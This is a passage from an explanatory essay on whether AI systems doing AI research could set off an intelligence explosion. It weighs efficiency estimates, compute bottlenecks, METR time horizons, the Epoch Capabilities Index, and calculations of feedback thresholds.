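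Estimates of efficiency differ even more than estimates of research input. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list several. If research input grows 2.4-fold a year, they imply these values of r:

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.5 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
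| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1.3 |
| All stages, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.5 |
| All stages, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.7 |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as efficiency. Pretraining is only one stage of development, and an estimate that covers every stage should be higher. The source of the gains is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better data rather than better algorithms. This matters for forecasts because some data improvements, such as removing poor text from web data, may be hard to repeat. Others could continue, since AI systems can help create new exercises for models to train on.

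### Whether experiments need more chips

Researchers have to test their ideas, and testing AI software takes a lot of computing power. If AI systems multiplied the number of researchers but the number of chips stayed the same, the new researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined whether research labour can make up for scarce computing power. They gathered 27 yearly observations of staff, wages and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers during those years. For every 1 percent fall in its relative price, the companies used about 2.6 percent more of it per employee. A response this strong suggests that companies can easily substitute researchers and computing power for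 each other, so plentiful automated researchers could make up for a lack of chips.

Whitfill and Wu then counted large experiments instead of raw computing power, because an experiment may be useful only if it is nearly as big as the largest models. Those models had grown so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. With this measure, the companies' mix of researchers and experiments hardly responded to prices, which means they need the two in fixed proportions. Extra AI researchers would then achieve almost nothing without extra experiments, and Whitfill and Wu consider a software explosion fairly implausible in that case.

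Their data cannot show which version is right. They had no yearly figures for the computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption means the number of large experiments a company can run never changes in their data, so the data reveal little about how companies would respond if that number changed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, another estimate for the same year put experiments at 90 percent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development, and final training runs at 10 percent.

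An intermediate assumption is that computing power accounts for two thirds of research input and labour for one third. Doubling the number of AI researchers would then raise research input by only 26 percent, because 2^(1/3) is 1.26. According to a summary posted with Ho and Whitfill's article on the Effective Altruism Forum, this cuts the effective value of r to about a third of its original value, and so below 1. Even their estimate for language models would fall from 1.9 to about 0.6.

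Software progress could still speed up greatly despite a shortage of chips. Davidson discusses this in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, using the same kind of formula that Kording and Marinescu apply to the whole economy. If the formula's exponent ρ is −0.2, computing power and research labour are complements, but an unlimited supply of AI researchers would still make software progress about 30 times as fast as today. More researchers could not raise the pace beyond that, and progress would slow as ideas got harder to find.

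AI researchers might also need less computing power for each experiment. Eth and Davidson point out that a fixed number of chips can run more experiments as software becomes more efficient. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI systems could also check designs for errors beforehand and stop unpromising experiments early. Chan and colleagues think the evidence is mixed, because researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in much larger models.

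A fixed stock of chips could also limit what better algorithms achieve. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others which found that many past improvements help large models much more than small ones. To show what this could mean, they give an extreme example in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

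Suppose T is 10. Improving A from 1 to 5 raises capability from 10 to 50, and improving it to 10 raises capability to 100. Any further improvement in A adds nothing until T increases. If T doubles to 20, the limit rises to 400. In this example, progress on fixed hardware reaches a pseudo-maximum that more chips would raise.

Real algorithms are unlikely to have such a sharp limit. Researchers may also have found improvements that favour large models simply because they expected models to keep growing. If computing power stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for improvements that don't need more of it.

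Training time is another constraint, and it determines much of what Ord calls the generation time. Chan and colleagues report that a training run can take three months or more. Companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten it. In Eth and Davidson's example, a 30-fold gain in efficiency lets a company train a model with ten times as much effective computing power in a third of the time. But each generation then improves less than it would if the company used the entire gain to build a better model.

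### Steady gains from growing inputs

The estimates of r describe efficiency, but people notice new abilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures these abilities with a time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent.

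In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. If several later models also scored "at least 16 hours", a chart of the results would show a plateau even if the models kept improving. The tasks are also mostly in software and research, so the horizon may be a poor guide to other kinds of work.

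Some of the rise comes from larger training runs. Tadepalli cites an estimate that better algorithms account for 46 percent of the growth in the time horizon, and growing computing power for the rest. By that estimate, the horizon would double only about every 285 days if computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. GPT-4 scored about 126, GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 167. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI later estimated a rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra averages about 16 points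 a year.

The index's growth therefore sped up once and then continued at a steady rate for about two years. The index shows neither a plateau nor the continually rising growth rate that a self-sustaining acceleration should produce, although any effect of the newest AI systems on research would appear only in later models.

Meanwhile, the inputs to AI research have grown quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, staff at leading AI companies 2- to 3-fold a year, and the world's total AI computing capacity about 3.3-fold a year.

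Steady gains from such fast-growing inputs are what diminishing returns would produce. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises by 6.5 points each time effective computing power grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Effective computing power is the actual computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A tenfold increase adds about 15 points, so three equal gains require these amounts of effective computing power:

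10, 100, 1,000

Each 15-point gain takes ten times as much effective computing power as the one before. If efficiency triples every year and actual computing power grows 4-fold to 5-fold, effective computing power grows 12-fold to 15-fold. That predicts a gain of 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than the index has actually gained. The growth in inputs is therefore enough to explain the steady rise, without any acceleration from AI systems that do research.

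If companies stopped increasing the computing power they use for training, the same calculation gives a gain of about 7 points a year from efficiency alone. That gain might not last, because efficiency has improved while the number of researchers and experiments was growing.

Spending cannot grow this fast forever. If a company's budget started at 1 percent of the world's economic output and tripled every year, it would exceed that entire output in a little over four years, so growth in inputs would have to slow well before then. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. That revenue helps pay for the current growth, but the companies still depend largely on investors.

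The cost of reaching any fixed level of AI ability can fall even as the cost of improving on the best models rises. Tadepalli cites another study by Gundlach and colleagues, who used the prices of openly available models to estimate how much computing power a model needs to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. After they removed the effect of better hardware, the computing power needed fell by a factor of about 3.2 each year.

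Some apparent evidence of diminishing returns comes from the upper limit on test scores. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) compares spending on AI research and development with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Yearly spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain in the score fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so the higher they are, the less room they have to rise. An increase from 60 to 80 percent halves the number of mistakes, and so does an increase from 90 to 95 percent, although it is only a quarter as large in points.

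### AI systems that do AI research

AI systems now do a large share of the work at the companies that build them. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote a few percent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. AI systems completed 1 percent of the company's AI research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 percent in August.

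The second figure comes from a study in which Anthropic divided its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the time staff spent on them, and had its own AI models rate how far AI had taken over each one. Anthropic published only the totals, according to Tadepalli, so other researchers cannot check the individual ratings.

AI doing a larger share of the work does not necessarily mean faster progress. If AI systems took over tasks that filled a quarter of the staff's time, and the staff used that time equally well on the remaining tasks, they would do those tasks a third faster (1/0.75 ≈ 1.33). The total gain could be smaller if the staff had to wait for experiments, or larger if AI also did work that nobody had time for before.

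Reports of how much AI speeds up work also vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain. Anthropic also counted about eight times as many lines of finished code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code are a poor measure of research, and people can misjudge their own productivity. In a 2025 experiment by Joel Becker and colleagues, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

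Tests of research ability give mixed results as well. Models often beat people at improving a program when the people have between 8 and 40 hours, but do badly on complex debugging. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with people's, its 2025 models made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

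Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether this help is enough for progress to sustain itself. They assume that efficiency and research input have both tripled each year, so r is 1. One more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes about 15 percent more efficiency, which at that value of r takes about 15 percent more research effort. If companies stopped adding people and chips, progress would accelerate only if each extra point made research more than 15 percent more productive.

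Cunningham and colleagues then compared this threshold with recent experience. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools may not have helped engineers at all. If the tools' help had since grown to the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported, each point would have raised productivity by about 9 percent (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Reaching the threshold would have taken a more than ninefold gain over those 16 points. They think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough.

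The conclusion depends on the disputed estimates of efficiency. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year instead of threefold, with all else in the calculation unchanged, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the estimated gain of 9 percent. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that its researchers find the systems very useful, but it may also mean that research input is growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower r and raise the threshold.

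The 9 percent figure is also an average since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain from each point is rising, because recent models help researchers much more than early ones did. The feedback could therefore become strong enough later, even if it has been too weak so far.

An acceleration in AI research could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves some parts of model training until they can't be improved much further. If a program uses half of a chip's potential speed, for example, better code can make it at most twice as fast. An acceleration could also be limited to tasks such as programming and mathematics, where AI systems can test their own answers quickly.

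Tadepalli adds that efficiency alone is not enough. If it were, a large enough group of first-year students could do better AI research than one of the field's leading scientists. AI systems must also become able to do tasks that only people can do now, or those tasks will eventually hold back all the others. As they gain abilities, they need to become more efficient, because doing more kinds of task on the same chips otherwise spreads their computing power more thinly.

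Tadepalli uses METR's data on task lengths to estimate how fast AI is taking over new tasks. He calculates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that still requires people. Three doublings would leave about 6 percent of that work to people. This calculation assumes that the long tasks in AI research follow the same pattern as those in METR's collection, and that a task's length determines whether AI can do it.

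In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires fast enough progress on both efficiency and new tasks, each expressed as a ratio that must be above 1. His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for new tasks, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. When he varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, both ratios were above 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training.

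The simulations' results depended heavily on a single number, the rate of growth in efficiency. None of the simulations in the slowest-growing fifth led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest-growing fifth.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Chan and colleagues, including Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, concluded the same month that productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but were probably approaching it. Both statements can be true, because AI systems already help build their successors, but on Cunningham and colleagues' central figures, progress would still slow if companies stopped adding people and chips.
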